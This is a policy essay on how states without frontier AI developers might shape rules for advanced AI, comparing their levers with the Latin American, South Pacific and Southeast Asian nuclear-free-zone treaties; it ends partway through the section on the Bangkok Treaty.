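# What regional treaty experience suggests about non-frontier states shaping advanced AI rules

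## What states without frontier AI can decide

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. In other countries, ministries and hospitals use the models, firms compete with foreign firms that use them, and attackers use them against the countries' networks. But the decisions that determine what the models can do are made abroad, under foreign law.

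Groups of states have written regional treaties about weapons and industries they did not have themselves. States without nuclear weapons wrote treaties about those weapons. South Pacific island states wrote one about drift-net fishing, though the fleets using huge drift nets in their waters were foreign, and African states wrote one about toxic waste that they had not produced but that foreign firms shipped to their ports. The results were mixed, but these treaties provide some of the best evidence on how far states without a technology can shape the rules for it.

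### Who builds the models

In early December 2026, the leading publicly available model was Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, reports that it scored 368 on an index the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to compare models over time. The best open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337. An Anthropic model had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The true gap may be wider, since companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

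Countries other than the United States and China do build models, but fewer and weaker ones. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China. South Korea had eight, according to figures from its science ministry cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The Brookings study compares the capital spending of five American companies in 2026, more than $700 billion and much of it for AI, with a European Union programme for large AI computing centres that offers up to €10 billion of public money and hopes to attract €20 billion more from investors. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the United States and China account for about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems, and the cost of staying at the leading edge grows two- to three-and-a-half-fold each year.

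Where a model is developed matters because training sets its capabilities, and every product built on the model inherits them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether a model can produce sexual images of children, which depends on its training data and safety tuning. The government of the country where the developer is based can require tests before release, demand a licence or order a halt, while other governments encounter the model only once it is finished.

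On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use Mythos, its most advanced model, or Fable, its more widely used one. Anthropic had just extended access to Mythos to institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). It could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. International users got Fable back on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the department published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. China could restrict its own companies' future models in much the same way.

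### Non-frontier states and middle powers

A non-frontier state is one that hosts no developer of frontier AI and so cannot regulate such models where companies make them. Nearly every country fits this definition. Much of the literature uses the term "middle powers" instead, though writers disagree about which states qualify. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* applies the term to advanced economies that have not yet settled their AI strategy, such as Japan, India, Canada and much of Europe. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, extends it to all states below great-power rank, including small ones. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, prefers the term "technological swing states" for countries with both technical capacity and room to manoeuvre between Washington and Beijing.

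Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power as a state that has no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models. They based the definition on a state's position in the AI economy rather than its wealth because a wealth test would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on developers anywhere. The definition also suits a comparison with older treaties because it starts from who has the technology and who lacks it. Middle powers are therefore the non-frontier states with enough market, resources or diplomatic weight to affect outcomes. Many Pacific island states are non-frontier states but not middle powers, and they matter a good deal in the treaty record.

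Some states are hard to classify. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues class both companies as below the frontier because outside estimates put their training runs under 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in a Californian law. Britain counts as a non-frontier state on this test, even though Google DeepMind is based in London, because DeepMind's parent company is American.

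### What remains in their hands

A state without frontier AI can still regulate how AI is used and supplied in its own territory. It can forbid a bank to use a given model, set conditions on what its own agencies buy, hold online platforms responsible for what they carry, and refuse permission for a data centre. Most of the AI rules that Schwab and colleagues mapped in twenty jurisdictions apply to users and suppliers in this way. Such rules need not be law. A Chilean expert told them that a recommendation from the national consumer agency, which industry at first resisted, had led chatbots on commercial websites to identify themselves as AI. But these rules do not change the model itself. Open-weight models are harder to control, because nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

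A government can also make access to its market conditional on following its rules. The European Union did this with data protection, where foreign firms rebuilt their systems to European standards and then had little reason to run a weaker version elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues set out both sides of the dispute over whether AI will follow the same path. Christoph argues that AI compliance can easily be split by market, since a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full European paperwork only to Europeans. Iradukunda answers that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that a separate model for each market would cost too much. A rule's influence abroad therefore depends largely on whether it forces a change in the model or only in its documentation. It also depends on the size of the market, because a company can more easily leave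 a small country than a large one, and the small country then loses the model.

Analysts see the most hope for states without frontier AI in the inputs they supply. Frontier models run on advanced chips, and Brookings lists the lithography systems, optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory that American industry buys from Europe, Japan and South Korea. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Winter-Levy considers positions like this valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. Chatham House, the London policy institute, advises governments to invest in one or two such niches and to trade their specialised capabilities to AI companies for guaranteed access.

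The evidence that a state gains leverage by controlling a supply chokepoint is weaker than enthusiasm for the idea suggests. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former senior officials from both sides of the 2022–2024 talks in which Washington pressed the Netherlands to stop selling an older class of ASML machine to China. The Dutch introduced export licences in June 2023. That October the United States claimed jurisdiction over further ASML models, and the Dutch aligned their rules the following year. None of the former American officials cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back, which they had done mainly out of regard for the alliance. ASML's light source comes from San Diego and its machines depend on American technology throughout, so a Dutch embargo would have ruined ASML as well as its customers.

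Dylan concludes that an input gives leverage only under three conditions: the leading power cannot easily replace it, losing it would hurt the leading power more than the supplier, and the supplier can withstand retaliation long enough to matter. The ASML negotiation was a single case about sales to a third country, and nobody in it was using ASML to gain influence over AI rules. Still, if the strongest chokepoint in the industry fails the second and third conditions, weaker ones probably do too. Energy, which Liu counts among the inputs, also looks weaker on the first condition, since many countries can offer power and land for data centres. Restricting an input can also destroy the leverage it gives. Liu notes that when Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea fostered its own producers.

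Non-frontier states hold 191 of the 193 votes in the United Nations General Assembly, though its resolutions on such matters are not binding. Helping to draft an agreement often matters more than voting on it, and few of these states get to do so. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped to negotiate its 2024 convention on AI. According to Schwab and colleagues, five were Latin American and the other six were rich; none came from Africa or from South or Southeast Asia. Joining one group can also limit a state's freedom to join others. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain group. As Brookings describes it, the draft bars members from also belonging to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations, wording broad enough to cover an independent club of middle powers. Reuters could not establish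 whether the department would send the letter.

Expertise is the least developed of the five levers. Tran argues that because even a developer cannot fully explain why a model behaves as it does, trust has to rest on certification, audits and disclosure. A competent third country could supply these where Washington and Beijing cannot check each other's claims. Some of this expertise exists. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model completed the intrusion in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. But Britain ran the test jointly with one of the two rivals, so it offers little evidence about whether a third country could broker between them. Such institutes also cannot act on what they learn, since none of those in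 the mapping of twenty jurisdictions has enforcement powers.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

States that want to use these levers together usually write a treaty. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets down the basic rule that a treaty creates duties only for states that consent to it. Non-frontier states can therefore agree to rules as strict as they like among themselves, but those rules don't bind a country with frontier AI until it consents.

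States consent to a treaty in stages. Delegates first negotiate a text. By signing it, a government signals that it means to join and takes on an obligation not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state then formally commits itself in law by ratifying the treaty, often after a vote in parliament. Even then, the treaty's terms aren't binding until it enters into force, which happens when a condition in the text is met, commonly a set number of ratifications.

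Unless the treaty forbids it, a state may attach a reservation, which exempts it from a provision or changes how the provision applies to it. Negotiators can also add a protocol, an agreement that states join separately from the treaty. In treaties on nuclear-free zones, protocols contain the promises that members want from outside powers. Parties can later amend the text, though an amendment normally binds only those that accept it. Most treaties also let a party withdraw after giving notice.

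Negotiators can get through the first stage by consensus or by majority vote. Under consensus, a proposal passes if no participant formally objects, so any one of them can stop it. Under majority rule, a proposal can pass despite objections. Both were tried with the treaty banning nuclear test explosions. In 1996 India blocked the text in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum that works by consensus. Australia then took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the vote could not make India join, and the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states, including India, ratify it. India never signed, the United States signed but did not ratify, and three decades later the treaty is still not in force. How consensus affects enforcement once a treaty exists is a separate problem.

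### Treaties as evidence about AI

Regional treaties are a fair comparison because they addressed a very similar political problem. States that lacked a technology, or suffered from a neighbour's use of it, tried to constrain those that had it, often without waiting for a global agreement. Many of these treaties are decades old, so there is a record of what governments did after signing them.

The comparison has serious weaknesses. There are only a handful of cases, and they are not independent, since later nuclear-free zones borrowed from earlier ones. Attempts that collapsed early leave little to study, so the record probably makes regional action look more successful than it is. With so few cases, it is also hard to separate the effect of a treaty from other causes, such as a technology becoming too expensive to keep. Cases like these can show that a mechanism is possible and how it worked,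 but not how often it would work.

These treaties also concern physical things. An inspector can count warheads, and a customs officer can open a container of waste. An AI model crosses borders as a file or as a service over the internet, and private companies own it. Woodward and Rogoyski recall the American export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which failed as the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software. Open-weight models closely resemble that case, but closed frontier models do so less because they run in large data centres full of scarce chips, and the June 2026 order showed how quickly a government can cut off access to them. The slow pace of treaties is a problem for both kinds of model. Ratification often takes years, whereas the best open-weight model in December 2026 was three months behind the public frontier.

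Four questions make the cases comparable:

1. Who held the technology? The technology holder is the state that owns or uses whatever the treaty tries to govern. A holder inside the region can sit at the table and block decisions; one outside it has to consent separately.
2. What lever did the other states have? They might control a port, a market or a fishing ground, or have little beyond votes and public embarrassment.
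3. What did the holder do? Signing a protocol, ratifying it with reservations and actually changing course are different outcomes, and a holder that changed course may have had reasons of its own.
4. What happened when a party broke the rules? Some treaties provide for inspections or a court, others only for consultation, and a procedure on paper may never have had a real test.

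## Latin America's treaty against nuclear weapons

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The rest of Latin America had no say, though a war could easily have spread there. Rodriguez, in *Mexican Leadership in Addressing Nuclear Risks, 1962-1968*, notes that Soviet plans targeted Mexican cities so that no help could reach the United States through them. On 14 February 1967 the region's governments opened for signature a treaty to keep nuclear weapons off their territory. It is usually called the Treaty of Tlatelolco, after the district of Mexico City where they negotiated it. It created the first nuclear-weapon-free zone in an inhabited region.

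### From the missile crisis to a text

Costa Rica proposed a regional arrangement in 1958, before the Cuban missile crisis, but failed to win support, according to *Tlatelolco Treaty*, a profile by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. Brazil took up the idea after African states called for a nuclear-weapon-free zone of their own. The missile crisis then gave other governments a reason to consider it. Alfonso García Robles, who was Mexico's ambassador to Brazil at the time, worked to bring them together, and in 1963 Bolivia, Brazil, Chile and Ecuador joined Mexico in backing a zone. He led the Mexican delegation through four rounds of talks between November 1964 and February 1967, and shared the 1982 Nobel Peace Prize for his work on disarmament.

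Brazil had changed its position on much of this by the time the talks began. A military coup in 1964 brought in a government that, according to CSIS's *Latin America Has Offered a Response to Nuclear Uncertainty* (2022), wanted to keep the option of using nuclear technology for military purposes. Brazil and Argentina, which had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes, both insisted on a right to "peaceful nuclear explosions", which were then a popular idea for large engineering works. Mexico replied that a peaceful device was no different from a bomb, and both superpowers agreed. Cuba stayed away from the talks. Wilson Center's *Latin America's Nuclear Weapon Free Zone* (2017) explains that Cuba wanted Guantánamo back and wanted the zone to cover Puerto Rico, the Panama Canal and every American base in the region.

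The treaty's central provision is a broad ban in Article 1 (NTI, *Tlatelolco Treaty Text*, 1967). Each party must use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes and must prevent anyone from testing, making, acquiring, storing or deploying nuclear weapons on its territory, whether for that party or for someone else. The ban on deployment would have covered the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 had Cuba been a party.

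The negotiators did not settle whether countries could carry out peaceful nuclear explosions. Article 18 allows them, even with devices similar to those in weapons, provided they comply with Articles 1 and 5. But Article 5 defines a nuclear weapon partly by its suitability for "warlike purposes", and nobody knew how to build a nuclear explosive that was unsuitable for them. Argentina and Brazil could therefore read Article 18 as permission, while Mexico read it as a ban.

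The treaty also does not cover transit, the passage of foreign ships and aircraft with nuclear weapons aboard. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassies*, sent in 1978, the negotiators considered forbidding members to allow transit and explicitly rejected this. Each state decides for itself whether to allow it. This was probably the most valuable omission for the United States, whose navy used these waters constantly.

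### Conditions that each state could waive

The negotiators also disagreed about when the treaty should take effect. Brazil wanted to wait for every state in the region and every nuclear power, since Cuba had shown that a single country could endanger all the others. Mexico thought this unrealistic for such a novel agreement and wanted the treaty to take effect country by country. The Wilson Center credits Chile with the compromise.

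Article 28 (Article 29 in the amended version) begins with Brazil's position. The treaty enters into force among the states that have ratified it once four things have happened:

1. All the eligible states in the region have ratified it.
2. All outside states responsible for territory in the zone have ratified Additional Protocol I.
3. All nuclear powers have ratified Additional Protocol II.
4. The parties have concluded agreements on inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna-based body that checks civilian nuclear programmes.

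The article's second paragraph lets each signatory waive any or all of these conditions by a declaration, made when it ratifies or later. The treaty binds a signatory immediately if it waives every condition, and otherwise only once the conditions it kept are met. Mexico and Brazil could therefore ratify the same text and be in quite different legal positions.

Once the treaty was in force for eleven states, they could set up its agency, which they did in 1969. Accounts differ on when the treaty entered into force. Chatham House's *How Latin America helped drive nuclear non-proliferation* (2022) and CSIS give 22 April 1968, while NTI gives 25 April 1969. The original text sets no single date because the treaty enters into force for each government individually.

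Within weeks, a US State Department intelligence memorandum, *The Latin American Nuclear Free Zone* (Denney, 1967), warned that "unenthusiastic" states could use the article to keep their own territory outside the treaty. Brazil did so in 1968 and Chile in 1974, by ratifying without waiving any conditions. Both could claim to support the zone while having few obligations to it beyond the general duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose.

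Waiving the conditions also meant that the treaty at first covered a smaller area. Article 4 describes a zone reaching far into the Atlantic and Pacific, but that zone takes effect only when all four conditions are met. Until then, the treaty covers only the territory of the states it binds, including their territorial sea and airspace. States that waived the conditions also lost a safeguard. If a new nuclear power appears after the treaty is fully in force, only states that kept the third condition may ask to suspend it.

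Even so, the record favours Mexico's judgement. France completed Protocol I only in 1992, and Cuba, the last state in the region, ratified the treaty in October 2002. If the negotiators had adopted Brazil's rule without the waiver, the treaty would have bound nobody for 35 years. The waiver let a core of willing states start work and the rest join later.

### What the outside powers promised

Only states in the region can join the treaty. The negotiators wrote two protocols for outside states, each addressing a different way a foreign power could bring nuclear weapons into the region's affairs.

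Additional Protocol I covers the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands, which govern territory inside the zone. They agree to keep those territories free of nuclear weapons under the treaty's terms. The Federation of American Scientists lists Puerto Rico, the US Virgin Islands and the naval base at Guantánamo Bay among the American territories covered.

Additional Protocol II is for the five countries that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They promise to respect the zone and not to contribute to any breach of the ban. They also promise never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's parties, which diplomats call a negative security assurance.

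All the powers eventually ratified, some very late. The dates for Protocol II come from the United Nations' *Protocols to the Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone Treaties*. Those for Protocol I come from NTI, which puts China's ratification of Protocol II ten days earlier than the UN does.

| Outside power | Protocol I: signed | Protocol I: ratified | Protocol II: signed | Protocol II: ratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
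| Britain | 20 Dec 1967 | 11 Dec 1969 | 20 Dec 1967 | 11 Dec 1969 |
| Netherlands | 15 Mar 1968 | 26 Jul 1971 | n/a | n/a |
| United States | 26 May 1977 | 23 Nov 1981 | 1 Apr 1968 | 12 May 1971 |
| France | 2 Mar 1979 | 24 Aug 1992 | 18 Jul 1973 | 22 Mar 1974 |
| China | n/a | n/a | 21 Aug 1973 | 12 Jun 1974 |
| Soviet Union | n/a | n/a | 18 May 1978 | 8 Jan 1979 |

The United States found it easier to promise restraint towards other countries than to accept limits on its own territory. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson* quotes a December 1965 letter in which Washington told the negotiators that it did not want Puerto Rico or the Virgin Islands in the zone. It kept this position for more than a decade. When the Carter administration reconsidered in 1977, the State Department's *Protocol I of the Treaty of Tlatelolco* advised first confirming that Puerto Rico would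 not object, and joining only on the understanding that transit rights survived.

The treaty and Protocol II both forbid reservations. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France instead attached "interpretive declarations", which in principle only explain how a state understands a text. In its declaration, printed in the United Nations' *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (1971), the United States restated each party's right to allow transit. It also treated every nuclear explosive as a weapon, which was Mexico's position against Argentina and Brazil. If a party launched an armed attack with help from a nuclear-weapon state, the United States "would have to consider" the attack incompatible with that party's duties under the treaty. This left the United States room to argue that its promise no longer applied.

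Moscow went further when it signed in 1978. The IAEA's *Communication reçue de l'Union des Républiques socialistes soviétiques* (1978) contains the full Soviet declaration, in which Moscow reserved the right to reconsider the protocol if a party committed aggression with a nuclear-armed state's support, or if another nuclear power broke its own commitments. Moscow also refused to recognise a zone extending beyond the parties' territory or to give effect to any amendment it had not approved, and it described transit as contrary to the treaty. The State Department objected to the transit claim and urged Moscow not to repeat it. The statement accompanying Soviet ratification that December did not mention transit, though it is unclear whether American pressure was the reason.

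The treaty's agency, known by its Spanish acronym OPANAL, regards some of these declarations as reservations in disguise. OPANAL's *Contribution of the Agency for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies two problems. France and Russia do not accept the full ocean zone, and the United States, Britain and Russia have qualified their promise for cases where a member commits aggression alongside a nuclear power. After its members asked for a plan in 2014, the agency drafted a replacement text for each of the four governments. All four replied that their declarations remained valid and that they did not expect to change them.

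The 1982 Falklands War tested how much the protocols covered, when Argentina accused Britain of violating the zone by sending nuclear-powered submarines and ships carrying nuclear weapons. The first charge was weak, because Article 5 excludes from its definition of a nuclear weapon any means of transport or propulsion that is separable from the explosive device. The second was factually correct. In 2003 the British defence ministry confirmed that some of its ships had carried nuclear depth charges, but maintained that Britain had not breached the treaty. The wider ocean zone was not yet in force during the war. Argentina had not ratified the treaty, so Britain's promise not to use nuclear weapons against the parties did not cover Argentina. Britain had also promised to keep nuclear weapons off the islands and out of their territorial waters, but a fleet carrying them could operate nearby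 without breaking that promise.

### OPANAL and the inspectors

OPANAL has three organs. Each member has one vote in the General Conference, which meets every two years. The Conference decides on the budget, inspections and breaches of the treaty by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, and on most other matters by a simple majority. A Council of five elected members, which also votes by simple majority, keeps the system running between sessions, and a General Secretary runs the staff. No member has a veto, so a state under suspicion cannot block a finding against itself.

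The agency can do less about a breach than its voting rules might suggest. Under Article 20, the General Conference draws the breach to the offender's attention and makes recommendations. If the breach might endanger peace, the Conference reports it to the United Nations, the Organization of American States and the IAEA. The agency cannot impose penalties itself. Article 7 also limits the effect of its decisions to the treaty's parties, so they do not bind the five nuclear powers. A complaint about one of those powers could go to the UN Security Council, where each of them has a veto.

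The treaty relies on the IAEA for technical work. The agency's safeguards combine accounting with inspections to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Each party must open talks on a safeguards agreement within 180 days of ratifying, and the agreement should be in force within eighteen months after that. García Robles counted the reliance on the IAEA among the treaty's innovations. It suited states with small budgets because they did not have to train their own inspectors. By 2016, according to the IAEA's director general, every member of OPANAL had a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

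Parties must also report twice a year that nothing forbidden has happened on their territory. Some have been late with even this modest duty, which OPANAL attributes to the number of ministries involved rather than any wish to hide something. In 2018 it introduced a one-page form that has improved reporting.

The first version of Article 16 gave OPANAL a stronger power of its own, to carry out special inspections. Any party that suspected another could ask the Council for one, and the Council had to arrange it immediately. Inspectors were entitled to "full and free access" to all places and information directly connected with the suspicion. The requesting party normally paid, which discouraged frivolous accusations.

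In August 1992 the General Conference gave up the region's power to carry out special inspections. Under the amended article, only the IAEA can carry them out, and a party's request goes to the IAEA through the Council. Another amendment bars recipients of the parties' reports from sharing them without consent. The region lost its independent means of investigating a member but gained the members it most needed. OPANAL says that Argentina, Brazil and Chile became parties mainly because of these amendments.

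### Argentina, Brazil and mutual inspection

For a quarter of a century the treaty did not fully bind Argentina or Brazil, the two Latin American states most capable of building a bomb. Argentina signed in 1967 but did not ratify. Brazil ratified but did not waive any of the conditions for the treaty to take effect. Both wanted to preserve the option of peaceful nuclear explosions, and both disliked rules that might leave them dependent on foreign suppliers. They were also rivals, and each had reason to fear binding itself first. In the mid-1970s Brazil's armed forces began a secret nuclear programme, and some foreign observers thought Argentina could soon have a weapon.

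The change began outside the treaty, after civilian governments returned to Argentina in 1983 and to Brazil in 1985. Their presidents started to visit each other's previously closed nuclear plants. In July 1991 the two countries agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. They also renounced peaceful nuclear explosions, reasoning that nobody could distinguish the explosive devices from weapons. To check on each other, they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro.

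Plant operators in Argentina and Brazil keep accounts of all their nuclear material, and the national authorities send these to ABACC. The agency sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. They compare the accounts with the material on site, take measurements and samples, and check the seals and cameras installed on earlier visits. Many of the inspectors work for their own country's nuclear institutions and carry out inspections for ABACC when it calls on them. A commission with two members from each country oversees the agency.

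This arrangement has inspections done by the people with the strongest motive to find a violation and the expertise to recognise one. It also treats both countries equally, which mattered to governments that had long objected to inspection by outsiders on unequal terms. The two neighbours could agree to overlook each other's secrets, but the four-party agreement that they and ABACC signed with the IAEA in December 1991 reduces this risk, because the IAEA also inspects the plants and reaches its own conclusions.

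With those arrangements in place, Argentina ratified the Treaty of Tlatelolco in January 1994, and Brazil waived the remaining conditions that May. OPANAL says the amendments of 1992 made this possible, which is plausible for the final step. But the two governments had already accepted mutual inspection a year before those amendments, so the treaty explains little of their change of policy. The Wilson Center claims more modestly that the original negotiations gave the two rivals a place to cooperate on nuclear matters. The treaty then offered them a regional commitment to join once they had settled matters between themselves.

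### How far the treaty moved the nuclear powers

On the whole, Tlatelolco codified a restraint that suited the nuclear powers. None of them clearly moved a weapon because of it. The Soviet Union had removed its missiles from Cuba in 1962 under a bargain with Washington, before the treaty talks began, and the treaty did nothing to keep them out afterwards because Cuba remained outside it until 2002. The United States kept its right to sail nuclear-armed ships through the region. According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume E–2*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Department reviewed Protocol II before signature and agreed to it, with a clarifying statement. Both superpowers already wanted fewer nuclear states, and the treaty required Latin American states to give up far more than it required of the superpowers.

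The nuclear-weapon states did make some concessions. The United States reversed its 1965 refusal and accepted a legal ban on nuclear weapons in Puerto Rico, the Virgin Islands and Guantánamo. All five nuclear-weapon states promised not to attack the parties with nuclear weapons. That promise is binding despite the states' declarations, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no equivalent. These concessions took a long time to win, but because they are law, they are harder for a government to reverse later. The region had little to bargain with beyond its own decision to forgo nuclear weapons and the embarrassment a power would face if it refused to sign.

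In June 1968 García Robles tried to put stronger pressure on the Soviet Union by advising his government not to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty that year unless Moscow signed Protocol II. Mexico signed the treaty in July anyway, and the Soviet Union did not sign the protocol for another ten years. The other four nuclear powers had ratified it by 1974, and being the only one outside may have influenced Moscow more than the threat did.

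The treaty had a clearer effect on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) itself, under which all members except the five nuclear-weapon states renounce nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union led the drafting in an eighteen-state committee in Geneva that included Mexico and Brazil. Mexican diplomats had just negotiated a treaty on the same subject, so they arrived with a tested text and a group of Latin American governments they could mobilise. García Robles told the United Nations in May 1968 that Tlatelolco was the better treaty because it constrained the nuclear powers more, defined a nuclear weapon more precisely and had a stronger control system.

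Mexico's most important contribution was its 1967 proposal that the nuclear powers accept an obligation of their own. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* traces Article VI, the NPT's disarmament article, to a first draft from Mexico, and its specific reference to nuclear disarmament to a suggestion from Sweden. The superpowers regarded disarmament as virtually non-negotiable, so the article commits the parties only to pursue negotiations in good faith. Mexico had pressed for more ambitious goals but refused to make its approval of the NPT conditional on concrete steps towards disarmament. In 1968 Mexico and other Latin American delegations proposed further changes, and Washington and Moscow accepted some of them. Hunt's *The Birth of an International Community* credits both Latin American leadership and cooperation between the superpowers for the final bargain.

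Latin American states did not always act as a bloc. Argentina and Brazil refused to support the NPT because it banned peaceful explosions by states without nuclear weapons, and Brazil denounced it as a restraint on developing countries' industry. Mexico's influence thus came less from regional unity than from being a go-between that both superpowers found useful. Mexico could improve the terms of a treaty the superpowers already wanted, but it could not get them to disarm.

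CSIS reads the treaty more critically, as reinforcing the United States' monopoly on nuclear weapons in the hemisphere. The text supports this. Article 4 leaves the continental United States out of the zone, and the parties agreed neither to have nuclear weapons of their own nor to host those of a US rival. But CSIS notes in the same analysis that they received limits on the use of nuclear force and access to civilian technology in return. They also had their own reasons to renounce the bomb, since an arms race between neighbours would have consumed money they wanted for development and made them targets. Cuba, which had the most reason to fear an American monopoly, was the last to ratify, in 2002, when the United States still held Guantánamo.

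## Nuclear-free zones in the South Pacific and Southeast Asia

Other regions later adapted the Latin American treaty, including its use of protocols to bind outside powers. The South Pacific adopted the Treaty of Rarotonga in 1985, and Southeast Asia adopted the Bangkok Treaty in 1995. Members of both keep nuclear weapons off their territory and want the five nuclear-weapon states to respect that. All five have signed the South Pacific protocols, and all but the United States have ratified them. None was known to have signed the Southeast Asian protocol by early December 2026.

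### French testing and the Treaty of Rarotonga

The main grievance in the South Pacific was nuclear testing. The United States and Britain had stopped testing in the Pacific by the end of 1962. France began in 1966 and exploded 193 devices at Moruroa and Fangataufa, two atolls in French Polynesia, over the next thirty years. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973. The court ordered France to avoid spreading fallout over the two countries while the case was pending, and France tested anyway. In 1974 France said it would move its tests underground, and the court closed the case because of that promise.

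In 1983 the Australian government took up the idea of a nuclear-free zone and brought it to the South Pacific Forum, whose members were Australia, New Zealand and the independent island states. In July 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour, killing a photographer, before it could sail to Moruroa to protest against French nuclear tests. Four weeks later, on the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, eight Forum members signed the treaty creating the zone on the island of Rarotonga. It entered into force in December 1986.

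Mexico had disagreed with Argentina and Brazil over whether the Latin American treaty allowed peaceful nuclear explosions. The Treaty of Rarotonga avoids that dispute by banning every "nuclear explosive device", whatever its purpose. Members also promise not to dump radioactive waste at sea. The zone runs from Australia's west coast to the edge of the Latin American zone, but most of it is high seas, where the treaty does not restrict freedom of navigation. The ban on stationing weapons applies only to members' land, their territorial sea and the waters enclosed by their islands.

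Article 5 lets each member decide whether foreign ships and aircraft may visit its ports and airfields, and whether they may cross its waters or airspace where international law gives them no right to do so. New Zealand and Australia, the two largest members, made opposite choices. In early 1985 New Zealand turned away an American destroyer because Washington would not say whether it carried nuclear weapons, and the United States suspended its security commitment to New Zealand the following year. Australia continued to admit American ships because it hosted American military bases and wanted to keep its alliance. In 2023 its foreign minister, Penny Wong, said that visits by American bombers were compatible with the treaty even though Washington neither confirms nor denies whether they carry nuclear weapons. Vanuatu considered the treaty too weak and stayed out for a decade.

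The Forum wrote three protocols for outside powers:

1. France, Britain and the United States apply the treaty's bans to their own territories in the zone, such as French Polynesia, Pitcairn and American Samoa.
2. All five nuclear-weapon states promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the members, or against territories that the first protocol covers.
3. All five promise not to test a nuclear device anywhere in the zone.

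The third protocol had no equivalent in Latin America, and France was the only power whose conduct it would have changed. The Soviet Union signed the two protocols open to it in December 1986, and China did so in February 1987. Neither had territory in the zone or tested there. That month the Reagan administration declined to sign, arguing that a spread of regional zones would undermine nuclear deterrence. Britain also declined, and France continued testing.

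President Mitterrand suspended the French tests in 1992. His successor, Jacques Chirac, announced in June 1995 that France would carry out up to eight more before accepting a global ban. Protesters rioted in Tahiti, shoppers in several countries boycotted French wine, and the Forum suspended its regular dialogue with France. In October, with the tests under way, France, Britain and the United States announced that they would sign the protocols in the first half of 1996. France carried out its sixth and last test on 27 January 1996, and the three governments signed in Fiji on 25 March. France ratified that September and Britain a year later.

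The United States has never ratified the protocols. President Obama sent them to the Senate in May 2011, saying they would require no change in American law, policy or practice. The Senate, which must approve them by a two-thirds majority, has not voted on them, so the protocols do not yet bind the United States to its promise not to use nuclear weapons against the members.

### The Bangkok Treaty's wider claims

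The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which decides by consultation and consensus, had a broader aim than ending nuclear tests. In 1971, while the United States was fighting in Vietnam, its five founding members declared that they wanted a zone of peace, freedom and neutrality. According to NTI's *Bangkok Treaty*, they made a nuclear-free zone the first major part of that plan, but an unfavourable political climate delayed a formal proposal until the mid-1980s. Ten Southeast Asian states signed the treaty on 15 December 1995, three years after the United States left its last large base in the Philippines. The treaty has since become the model for a proposed regional agreement on lethal AI.

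Much of the treaty follows the earlier zones. Members give up nuclear weapons, accept IAEA safeguards and decide for themselves whether to allow port visits and transit. According to the United Nations' *Treaty of Bangkok*, the treaty goes further in the area it covers and in the promise its members seek from the nuclear powers.

The zone includes the members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones as well as their territory. An exclusive economic zone extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, compared with 12 for the territorial sea. The coastal state controls the fish, oil and gas there, but foreign ships, including warships, can sail much as they would on the high seas. The continental shelf, the seabed off a coast, can extend further. Most of the South China Sea lies within these areas, and China and several ASEAN members have overlapping claims there.

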